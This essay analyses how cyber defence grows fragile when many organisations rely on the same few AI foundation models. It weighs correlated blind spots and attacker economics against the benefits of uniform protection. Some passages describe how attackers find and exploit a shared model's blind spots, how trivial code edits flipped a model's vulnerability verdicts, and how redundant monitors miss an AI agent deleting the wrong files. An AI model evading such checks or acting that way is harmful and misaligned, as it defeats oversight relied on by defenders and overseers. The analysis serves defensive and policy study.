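# Shared blind spots when most cyber defenders rely on the same few AI models

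## AI models as shared cyber defenders and how they fail together

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computer systems, detecting those who get in, and repairing the weaknesses they used. A growing part of this work relies on foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. These are large AI models, each trained once on broad data, on which companies build many different products. A defensive model is a foundation model, or a product built on one, that finds flaws, reviews code, detects attacks or responds to them.

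Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few exist. Thousands of organisations that chose their security products separately can therefore end up depending on the same two or three models. If one of these models misclassifies an attack as harmless, the attack may get through wherever that model is used.

Governments and AI companies are both encouraging defenders to adopt AI. In mid-2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States urged organisations to use AI in their defences. According to Toby Murray, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne, they did so because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. Murray himself thinks organisations should fix the basics first. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited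 window"* describes an open letter, published in August, asking that defenders get the most advanced AI tools while there is still time to prepare. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others signed it, and several of the signatories sell those tools.

### The four jobs

Defenders search software already in use for mistakes an attacker could exploit, but simply asking a model to search a large body of code works badly. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, found that a single session covers a fraction of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line program, and that a model asked for bugs will report bugs whether or not the code has any. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* describes the eight-stage process his team uses instead. About fifty narrow searches run in parallel, each for one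 class of attack. A second agent, running on a different model, then tries to disprove every finding, and a later stage checks whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. Results vary a lot between programs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, got one confirmed low-severity flaw from Anthropic's Mythos model, fewer than earlier AI tools had found.

Code review happens before software is released. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* introduced Claude Security, a product that runs scheduled and targeted scans of a customer's code and tracks what happens to the findings. A flaw that a reviewer misses at this stage reaches everyone who installs the program.

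Defenders detect attacks by watching messages, files, network traffic and user accounts for signs of an intruder. In a World Economic Forum survey, 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, 52% of them to detect phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and 46% to respond to intrusions and anomalies. The survey covered AI in general, so it doesn't show how many of these tools use foundation models.

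The last job is sorting and responding to alerts. Security software produces far more alerts than analysts can read, and many are false alarms. According to *Daybreak Defense Network*, OpenAI's page listing its security partners, Elastic uses OpenAI's models to sort alerts, and Proofpoint uses them to investigate incidents and recommend next steps, which a human then controls. Other products let customers reduce the human's role to nothing.

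### From one model to many products

An organisation rarely deals with the foundation model directly. The model, sometimes a variant tuned for security work such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, is connected to tools and kept on task by software called a harness, which a company builds around it. The harness sits inside a security vendor's platform, which supplies the logs, alerts and lists of machines. A consultancy may run the platform for the customer. Most of the leading models are API-only, meaning they stay on their provider's computers and the product sends requests to them. The customer sees the brand of the platform or consultancy and may never learn which model it uses.

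Competing security brands do build on the same AI models. OpenAI's page names 16 security companies and describes what each does with OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) lists offerings from Wiz, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, TrendAI and several consultancies that use Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models. It states that all of them run "on the same underlying Opus capability". Four vendors appear on both companies' pages.

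| Vendor | What it does with OpenAI's models | What it does with Anthropic's Opus |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Assesses risk in customers' cloud systems | Hunts for unknown flaws in customers' applications |
| Palo Alto Networks | Finds exposures and tests attack paths | Finds hidden flaws and maps how they combine |
| TrendAI | Turns newly published flaws and patches into intelligence | Researches flaws and shields customers until a patch arrives |
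| SentinelOne | Analyses risky code, malware and evidence of intrusion | Has an offering in development |

A company that switched from CrowdStrike's service to Palo Alto's to get an independent view could find that both use Opus. Hiring a consultancy may not help either, since Accenture and PwC work with Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* also lists them as service partners.

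Two products built on the same model can still differ. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth, with a score of 13, when the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models as autonomous attackers on a live network. With a harness added, the same model scored 80 and rivalled the leader. If harnesses matter as much in defence, two vendors could get quite different verdicts from the same model. That is a guess, since The Next Web notes that nobody has published a test of the defensive side.

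Some products also offer more than one model. A screenshot in Palo Alto Networks' *The Frontier AI SOC Has Arrived* shows a menu with two Google models and two Anthropic models, and CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026) describes the company's framework for building AI agents, which lets defenders choose a model for each task. Each task still goes only to the model the customer picked, so this choice doesn't provide a second opinion. Cloudflare comes closer by having a different model try to refute the first one's findings. However, a checker that sees only those findings can remove false alarms but can't recover a flaw that the first model never reported.

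### How few suppliers there are

In October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses that pay their bills through the finance company Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which was in third place and growing quickly. These figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), which also reports that four model lines, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, took 69.5% of spending. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of them, or half of those that buy AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many businesses therefore already have a second supplier, even if they don't use it to check the first. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the adoption shares count who pays but not how much they use, and that Ramp's customers are mostly in the United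 States.

The order is different among very large companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives and found OpenAI's models in production at 78% of their companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes the result as an oligopoly. The firm's own account, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, reports that Anthropic's models were in production at 44% of the companies and that OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models. An older count from mid-2025, Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, put Anthropic first with 32% of enterprise use, followed by OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. The two surveys rank different companies first, but both show a market led by very few companies.

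None of them separates security products from the rest. The closest thing to evidence for security products is the partner lists, which show that a vendor uses a model but not how much the product's verdict depends on it. Not all models are supplied only through an API, either. CrowdStrike is working on detectors built from open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

It is uncertain whether the concentration will last. Kharazian has argued that newcomers in this industry can unseat leaders within months. But *Frenemies at the frontier*, a post in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, argues that customers who have built their data controls and logging around one laboratory's interface would have to rebuild them to leave. Both could be true, in which case the leading laboratories would change but remain few.

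### Monoculture and the single point of failure

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that all or most of them share a weakness. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of a single variety. In a monoculture of defensive AI models, the main concern is blind spots, which are classes of attacks or flaws that a model reliably fails to recognise. When many organisations share a blind spot, their failures are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than independent failures would.

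The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, discusses the general problem as one of single points of failure. According to the report, when one model powers many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them, across several sectors at once. Buying from different developers may not fully remove this risk, the report adds, because separately built models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses. Fixing a model after deployment is also difficult because changing it disrupts the work of everyone who relies on it.

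Their examples are healthcare, finance and education. The series' earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) named cybersecurity, though only as a field where comparable risks "could potentially arise" if similar AI systems came into wide use. Given the partner lists of 2026, that condition looks close to being met. Both editions describe a mechanism but do not estimate how often it would operate or how bad the result would be.

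### Evaded, compromised or out of action

A shared defence can fail everywhere in three ways, which people often discuss as if they were one.

An attacker can evade an AI detector or reviewer by shaping an attack so that the model classifies it as harmless. The defence keeps running and its reports look normal, so nobody has a reason to check. The attacker must still deliver the attack to each target, and the number of vulnerable targets depends partly on transfer, which is how well an evasion developed against one model works against another.

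An attacker can also take over the defence itself. In a supply-chain compromise, the intruder breaks into a supplier and reaches its customers through the product or its updates. Security tools need deep access to the systems they watch, and whoever controls a tool gets the same access, so the model's skill at recognising attacks hardly matters.

The defence can also stop working, with or without an attacker. The cause can be a bad update, a provider's outage or a government order, as when the US government caused Anthropic to block access to its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. The interim report's example was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a widely used AI service with requests until it can no longer answer. When the defence fails this way, customers at least know that they have lost their protection.

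The failures occur at different layers, so a precaution against one may not protect against another. An organisation that buys from two vendors is partly protected if either ships a bad update. But if both vendors use the same model, both products have that model's blind spots, and both stop working when its provider has an outage. A vendor that can switch between two models may be able to keep working through an outage, but the second model may still miss the same attacks as the first.

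### A thousand organisations

Suppose that a thousand organisations face the same attack, and that each has a 1% chance of missing it.

If 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of missing an attack, and the misses are independent, about 10 suffer a breach. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3. The number of breaches falls between 4 and 16 more than 95% of the time. The chance that all 1,000 miss the attack is 1 in 10^2,000, which is effectively zero.

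If all thousand companies rely on one model that gives them all the same verdict, there is a 99% chance that none is breached and a 1% chance that all are. The average number of breached companies is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 100. Ten breached companies can hire outside help and borrow from their neighbours, but a thousand breached on the same day compete for the same few responders.

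Real cases lie somewhere between fully independent and identical misses, and even a small correlation makes the number of breaches much more variable. If each of *n* organisations has a chance *p* of missing the attack, and the misses of any two have correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of breaches is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With a thousand organisations, *p* = 1% and ρ = 0.01, one organisation's miss raises another's chance of missing from 1% to about 2%, which hardly anyone comparing two companies would notice. Yet the standard deviation across all thousand more than triples, from about 3 to about 10. At ρ = 0.1 it reaches 32.

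The dispute is largely about two assumptions in the example. First, it assumes the shared model misses 1% of attacks, just as the separate defences do, when the usual reason for sharing a model is that it is better. If the shared model missed only one attack in a thousand, the average would drop from 10 breaches to 1, but all thousand organisations would still be breached together when it missed. Second, the example assumes the attacker tries only once. An attacker who can make a hundred different attempts, each with its own 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the shared model misses. Against separate defences, the same hundred attempts would breach about as many organisations on average, but the first attempt would already breach about ten, which would warn the rest.

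People who accept this arithmetic still hold three different positions. Some argue that shared models make defence fragile because they turn many small, separate failures into one that reaches everybody. Others think uniform protection is worth that risk, since most organisations would defend themselves worse alone and a strong common model prevents more harm than its rare failures cause. A third group would keep the common service but build variety into it, so that its users benefit from a strong model without all receiving the same verdict.

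## The case that shared models make defence fragile

The argument that a shared defence is fragile predates today's AI models. In September 2003, seven security specialists made it about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They cited estimates that Windows had 94% or more of its consumer market in the United States. Most of the world's computers were therefore open to the same attacks at the same time.

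### A warning about Windows

Geer and his co-authors were thinking mainly of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Nimda and Slammer had attacked millions of Windows machines, and SoBig had just helped make August 2003 the costliest month so far, by one security firm's estimate. These worms spread quickly because the next computer was likely to have the same flaws as the last. Nimda could get in through any of five flaws. A patch for the flaw Slammer used had been available for six months when the worm appeared, but many machines still lacked it.

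The case depends on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A spare server protects against random faults, such as a broken disk, but not against a worm that can reach both servers if they have the same flaw. Protecting against the worm requires some machines of a different kind.

Geer and colleagues also blamed Microsoft's own conduct, arguing that the company tied its applications to Windows so tightly that customers couldn't leave and the code became too complex to secure. They estimated from the size of the code that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems. This part of their case doesn't automatically apply to other dominant products, although they wrote that their comments would hold for any company in a similar position.

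The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" made its boldest proposal about market share: no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. The paper also called for Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems. It argued that splitting the company in two would achieve little, because that would leave two monopolies.

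The publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft during the antitrust case, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report came out. Three years later, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), he thought the risk was the same.

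### From operating systems to AI models

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) applies Geer's argument to foundation models. Developers use overlapping training data and similar designs, and they increasingly train new models on the outputs of a few leading ones, which would help explain why separately built models may share weaknesses. The paper proposes measuring this overlap in weaknesses by counting how many distinct attacks it takes to defeat a given share of a collection of models. A collection of ten models is diverse if each needs its own attack, and close to a monoculture if two attacks defeat all ten.

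*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several AI agents running on the same base model can fail on the same input at the same moment. Adding more of these agents as backups provides redundancy without diversity, so it gives less protection than it appears to.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is concerned with what happens inside a single organisation when one family of models writes the code, reviews it and tests it. Let *b* be the chance that the model writing the code introduces a flaw in a given task, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks that end with an undetected flaw is

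average of *b* × average of *t* + the covariance of *b* and *t*,

where the covariance is positive if the two models struggle with the same tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks the writer introduces a flaw 55% of the time and the reviewer misses it 55% of the time, and on all other tasks both figures are 5%. Each model then has an average failure rate of 10%. If their difficulties were unrelated, 1% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw, but here it is 3.25%. Ghanem expects a shared model to increase this overlap, because a model that tends to write a certain flaw also tends to see nothing wrong with it. He presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured it across all three roles.

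*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper, models an attacker's incentives when a fleet of AI agents is built on one foundation model. If finding a weakness costs the same however large the fleet is, but the attacker's gain grows with every agent added, then a larger fleet is a more attractive target. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it shows how the danger could grow but doesn't estimate its size. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity.

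### The argument in five premises

Put together, these works support an argument with five premises, and each needs something in order to hold.

1. Many defenders share a model. The partner lists and market surveys make this plausible, but a shared supplier isn't enough. The model's verdict has to decide whether an attack gets through. If a vendor uses a model only to summarise alerts that other software has raised, a blind spot in the model doesn't affect what the product detects.

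2. The model has blind spots that an attacker can find. Every detector misses something, so what matters is whether finding it costs less than it is worth. Ghanem cites a test in which trivial edits to a program changed GPT-4's judgement of whether the code was vulnerable. One kind of edit did so in about one case in six, another in about one in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may be much steadier. But an attacker needs only one blind spot, provided that the model misses the attack consistently.

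3. What defeats one user defeats the rest. For this to hold, products that share a model must also give it similar information and instructions, or the same attack may get different verdicts. The attacker also needs a way in. A flaw in Windows gave a worm control of the machine, whereas a blind spot in a detector only stops the alarm from sounding. The attacker still has to find a stolen password or an unpatched program at each target. Code review is an exception, because a flaw that the reviewer misses in a widely used program is itself a way into every organisation that installs it.

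4. The attacker can strike many targets before anyone notices and fixes the fault. Somebody has to discover a silent evasion by other means, such as money missing from an account, and that could take hours or months. The repair may be quicker than it was for Windows, where each owner had to install the patch. The provider of an API-only model can change it once for everybody. This premise therefore depends more on slow discovery than on slow repair.

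5. Simultaneous breaches cost more than the same number spread over time. This is true if victims need the same scarce help or depend on one another. Suppose that incident-response firms can take on 20 new cases a week. If a thousand breaches occur at a rate of ten a week, nobody waits. If all thousand occur on one day, the last victim waits about 50 weeks and the average wait is about 25. But if each victim is a small shop that loses $500 and carries on, the total is the same whether the losses come together or not.

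The first three premises are enough to show that failures would be correlated. The claim that this is dangerous for society as a whole also depends on the other two. Even without the fifth, a monoculture could increase the number of attacks, because it changes how much an attacker can earn.

### What an attacker can earn from one evasion

If an evasion costs $100,000 to find and each target yields $500, the attacker has to reach 200 targets to break even. If a thousand organisations are divided equally among several unrelated models, and the evasion works against only one of them, the attack is profitable only when there are fewer than five models.

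| Number of models | Targets per evasion | Income per evasion | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 profit |
| 2 | 500 | $250,000 | $150,000 profit |
| 5 | 200 | $100,000 | None |
| 10 | 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 loss |

If defenders use ten different models, an attacker who cares only about money won't launch the attack. Variety then prevents the attack, which is a greater benefit than limiting its damage.

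The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would not deter this attacker. With two models, each evasion would reach only half the organisations, but the attacker could pay for two evasions, breach all thousand organisations and still make $300,000. Deterring the attacker would take more than five models with equal market shares, and a larger market would need more. If ten thousand organisations used the same ten models, each model would guard a thousand and every evasion would be profitable again.

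The example assumes that all the models are equally hard to evade. A provider that protects everyone can afford to spend more on security than ten small ones can. If that raised the cost of an evasion above $500,000, the single model would deter the attacker too. If each of the ten models cost only $30,000 to evade, variety would achieve very little, because an attacker could breach all thousand organisations for a total profit of $200,000.

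It also assumes that an evasion that works on one model will fail on the others. If the attacker can try the same evasion on the other 900 organisations at no extra cost, and it works on just over 11% of them, the attack reaches 200 targets and pays even with ten models in use.

An attacker's profit also depends on how long the attack goes undetected. An attacker who can reach 50 targets an hour has to stay undetected for four hours to break even, so quick discovery can deter an attack even in a complete monoculture.

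Some attackers aren't after money. An intelligence agency that wants one ministry's files may pay for an evasion whichever model the ministry uses, and is largely indifferent to how many others share that model. A government that wants to disrupt another country may value a thousand simultaneous breaches far above $500 each, so it would pay more for an evasion if many targets shared the same model.

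### Why an attacker differs from chance

A vendor's 99% detection rate, even if truthfully reported, is an average over a sample of attacks. It is a good guide to future losses only if future attacks resemble that sample, and attackers can choose ones that don't. Ghanem points out that users shrug off a recommendation system's mistakes, while attackers look for mistakes in a defence and exploit them repeatedly.

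Suppose a thousand organisations rely on one model, which always misses ten of a thousand equally common types of attack. The model detects 99% of attacks when attackers choose a type at random, but an attacker who has learned which ten types it misses can breach every organisation. If the organisations were instead divided equally among ten models with the same detection rate but unrelated blind spots, an attack of one of those types would breach the 100 that use the model the attacker studied and, by chance, about nine of the others.

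Nagaraj and Lee use this difference to separate accidents from attacks. A faulty update can hit every user at once, but its timing is accidental, whereas an attacker can choose the timing, the targets and the weakness to exploit.

Adding similar monitors doesn't remove the errors they share. If *N* monitors each make errors with variance σ² and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]. With *r* = 0.1, ten monitors reduce the variance to 19% of the original, a hundred reduce it to about 11%, and no number reduces it below 10%. This formula describes random noise, and a deliberate attack can be worse. If every monitor counts the files an AI agent deletes but none checks which files they are, adding more of these monitors won't reveal that the agent is deleting the wrong ones.

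Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one AI model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the common part of the risk. This follows from their theoretical model, which assumes that some harm is irreversible and that nobody can intercept it once it starts. But companies can often stop or undo the harm from a breach by cancelling a payment or restoring files from a backup.

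### The limits of the comparison with crops

Geer and colleagues wanted computer users to follow the example of farmers who plant more than one crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a quick analogy with farming shouldn't convince anyone about algorithms. They ask instead what a shared algorithm does in a particular setting, mainly hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many, though a shared algorithm may change who is left out.

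That reassuring result doesn't carry over to security, which the paper doesn't analyse. A candidate who takes one job leaves the others open, but an attacker who has robbed one company can go on to rob the next, so the number of breaches isn't fixed in advance. Hedden and Raghavan note that their result fails where there is no such limit, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

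Their objection to the analogy is still fair. In security, the analogy understates the danger because attackers, unlike a fungus, can study their target to find its weakness. But it also overstates the danger in three ways. A model with one blind spot still stops other attacks, while a blight can kill the whole plant. A provider can often correct a model while it is in use, but a farmer can't replace a crop mid-season. And most evasions have to be delivered to each target, whereas a blight spreads from plant to plant by itself.

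Hedden and Raghavan also discuss applicants who learn to score well without being any better at the job. In one model of this behaviour that they cite, applicants benefit most when there is only one test to aim at. They reply that an applicant facing many different tests might choose one employer and prepare for that employer's test. An attacker could likewise choose one of the ten models and ignore the rest. That would lose money at $500 a target, but it would make money if a single customer of the chosen model were worth more than $100,000.

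## The case for giving everyone the same strong protection

The Slammer worm, which Geer and colleagues cite against uniformity, also supports uniform protection, because it infected machines whose owners hadn't installed an existing patch. A service that automatically patched or shielded every machine would have stopped it without anyone changing operating systems. People who favour uniform protection think most harm happens when an organisation has a known weakness and nobody with the time or skill to fix it.

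Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the monoculture argument was oversimplified, because attackers change their methods as defences change. They recommended standardising on a single system but automatically varying its copies. Another reply is that running two operating systems costs more, because a company has to employ people who understand both, and many small companies have nobody who understands even one.

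Suppose that 900 organisations each miss 1% of attacks and another 100, with no security staff, miss 20%. An attack on all of them breaches 29 on average, and 20 of those are in the weak group. If the weak group adopts a service that misses only 1%, the average falls to 10. This works even if none of the other 900 join, so the example supports making a strong model available to everyone who lacks one, but not asking everyone to use it.

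Breach statistics only partly support the premise. Verizon's 2025 breach report, cited in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), found that one in five incidents not caused by error or misuse began with the exploitation of a flaw. That figure doesn't separate old flaws from new ones, so it can't show that most breaches exploit known weaknesses. It does mean that most of these incidents began in some other way, and finding more software flaws wouldn't have prevented them.

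### One repair for every customer

The clearest advantage of a shared service is in fixing flaws. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that could let an attacker take over a server. Nearly 70% of websites needed to update their core software, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), and the operators of millions of separately managed servers had to do the work.

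Cloudflare's firewall filters traffic on its way to customers' websites. The company switched on rules against the PHP flaws at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, nearly eleven hours before PHP's developers were scheduled to release their patch at 14:00, according to The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark*. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reported that the rules also covered customers on free plans, which gave them some protection before the patch was due.

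Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* reports that the total reached millions within a day. It is unclear how many succeeded. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack, while Amazon's threat researchers described the flaw as "being broadly exploited". Without a count of successful attacks on unprotected sites, nobody can work out how many breaches the firewall prevented.

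Two other cases resemble the PHP one. Cloudflare deployed a rule against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, on 2 December 2025 and publicly linked the rule to the flaw a day later, according to its *WAF Release* (2025). In July 2026 the WordPress security team warned Cloudflare about two flaws before announcing them. The resulting rules also covered free customers, according to Molteni, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*.

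In the WordPress and PHP cases, the people who found the flaws or maintained the software warned defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of preparation before the PHP announcement. An attacker who finds a blind spot in a defensive model won't warn anyone, so the provider has to learn of it from the attacks.

When one provider serves many organisations, a single report can lead to a repair that protects all of them. Suppose an attack gets past every available defence, and each victim has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. If one provider serves all thousand organisations and repairs the fault after the first report, the attack breaches about 100 of them on average. If five providers serve 200 organisations each and don't share reports, each has to wait for a report from its own customers, and the average total is about 430. Five competing providers could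 get much of the benefit without merging if they shared reports promptly.

Foundation model vendors may not be able to match Cloudflare's speed. Cloudflare's engineers can add a firewall rule without changing the others, but correcting a model's blind spot may require retraining and could change its other verdicts. A vendor could put a written rule in front of the model while working on a lasting fix, but such rules have limits. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, called the PHP rules "a STOPGAP only". Cloudflare's *Changelog* lists several flaws in React and a related tool, Next.js, that the firewall could not block.

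Fast central changes are also risky. While adjusting its firewall to protect customers from the React flaw, Cloudflare turned off an internal testing tool. That change reached all its servers within seconds and triggered an old bug, which affected customers accounting for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). A setting that protects one customer can also block another's legitimate visitors. Cloudflare had been rolling out the firewall adjustment gradually, but it caused so many false alarms that the company dropped its plan to apply it automatically to everyone.

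### What automated defence has achieved

The most useful public test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

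The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 were in Java programs, and none of the six real flaws in C were patched. The often-quoted cost of about $152 is for each successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists or patching it. The whole round cost about $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws patched (43 planted and 11 real), including failed attempts and work that several teams duplicated.

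Seven different systems found the 54 planted flaws between them. The result shows that automated defence can work, but it doesn't show that any one system would have found all 54. If the teams found different flaws, the total partly supports using a variety of systems.

Results from 2026 are larger but come mostly from the companies selling the models. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search their software for flaws. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

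Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. They found 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs came much more slowly. Of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May, 75 had patches. Companies using the Claude Security product on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Those volunteers would still have limited time even with a better model.

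By November the backlog had grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public totals and only 217 marked as fixed. This comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings hadn't reached a maintainer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 4,866 findings that maintainers had received but not fixed. On those numbers, they had fixed about 4% of what they received. Anthropic said in October that it lacked the people to check its findings.

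Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. He confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors in 2003, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. The second explanation would fit the view that basic protection for weak organisations matters more than finding obscure flaws.

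OpenAI makes similar claims for its programme, Daybreak. Its Codex Security tool scanned 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). OpenAI counts more than 500,000 findings as fixed, but it relies on an automatic judgement that each one was. In November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, and said it had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. OpenAI also spent $1.2 million on a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that covered 948 potential flaws, or about $1,300 each. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two accounts of that work, one that the model developed attacks for the 948 flaws and the other that it prepared patches.

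These programmes are good evidence for paying for strong models, but weaker evidence for giving everyone the same one. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer, whichever model protects their network. If five companies each search Firefox with a different model, only one has to find the flaw. OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Mythos can therefore both help the same users without those users depending on either.

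Detecting attacks is different because each organisation depends on its own defence to recognise them. There is little public evidence on detection. Anthropic's May update gives one example, a bank where Mythos helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. One success can't show how often the model misses an attack, and the case for uniform protection depends most on that rate.

### One good model or five uneven ones

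Suppose a thousand organisations can defend themselves in one of two ways. Under option A, they all use one model, which misses 1% of ordinary attacks. Under option B, they split into five groups of 200, each with its own model, and the five models miss 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. An ordinary campaign against all of them breaches an average of 10 organisations under A and 30 (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10) under B. The group with the worst model under B suffers five times as many breaches as the group with the best.

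Each model also has an independent 5% chance each year of a wholesale evasion, which gets past it at every organisation that uses it.

| | Option A: one model | Option B: five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average breaches from one ordinary campaign | 10 | 30 |
| Average breaches a year from wholesale evasion | 50 | 50 |
| Yearly chance that all 1,000 organisations fall | 5% | About 3 in 10 million |
| Yearly chance that at least one group falls | 5% | About 23% |

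A and B have the same average loss from wholesale evasion because B has five times as many models that can fail, but each failure affects a fifth as many organisations. B will have a bad year about once every four or five years, usually with 200 breaches, while A will have one about once every twenty years, with 1,000 breaches.

With one ordinary campaign a year, A averages 60 breaches and B averages 80, so A is better if every breach costs the same. Suppose instead that each breach costs *k* times as much when all thousand organisations are breached together. Counting the cost of an ordinary breach as 1, A's average yearly cost is 10 + 50*k*, and B's is still about 80. The two are equal when *k* = 1.4, so B is better if breaches cost over 40% more each when every organisation is breached at once.

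Ordinary attacks come more often than once a year, though, and each campaign adds to A's advantage. With *c* campaigns a year and a yearly chance *q* of wholesale evasion, the two options cost the same when

*k* = 1 + 0.02*c*/*q*.

| Ordinary campaigns a year | Break-even *k* if *q* = 1% | Break-even *k* if *q* = 5% | Break-even *k* if *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 11 | 3 | 1.5 |
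| 12 | 25 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

With a campaign every month and a 5% chance of wholesale evasion, each breach in a joint collapse would have to cost nearly six times as much as usual for B to be better. Supporters of uniform protection expect many ordinary attacks and few wholesale evasions, so their estimates fall towards the bottom left of the table, while those who fear monoculture expect the reverse.

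A joint loss might cost more partly because victims have to queue for outside help. If responders can take on 20 new cases a week, a thousand victims wait about 25 weeks on average, while 200 wait only about five. With one campaign a year and a 5% chance of wholesale evasion, B becomes better if each week of waiting adds more than about 2% to the cost of a breach. With a campaign every month, each week would have to add well over 20%. A hospital's costs could easily rise faster than that if it can't treat patients while it waits, but an office's might not if it can restore its files from a backup.

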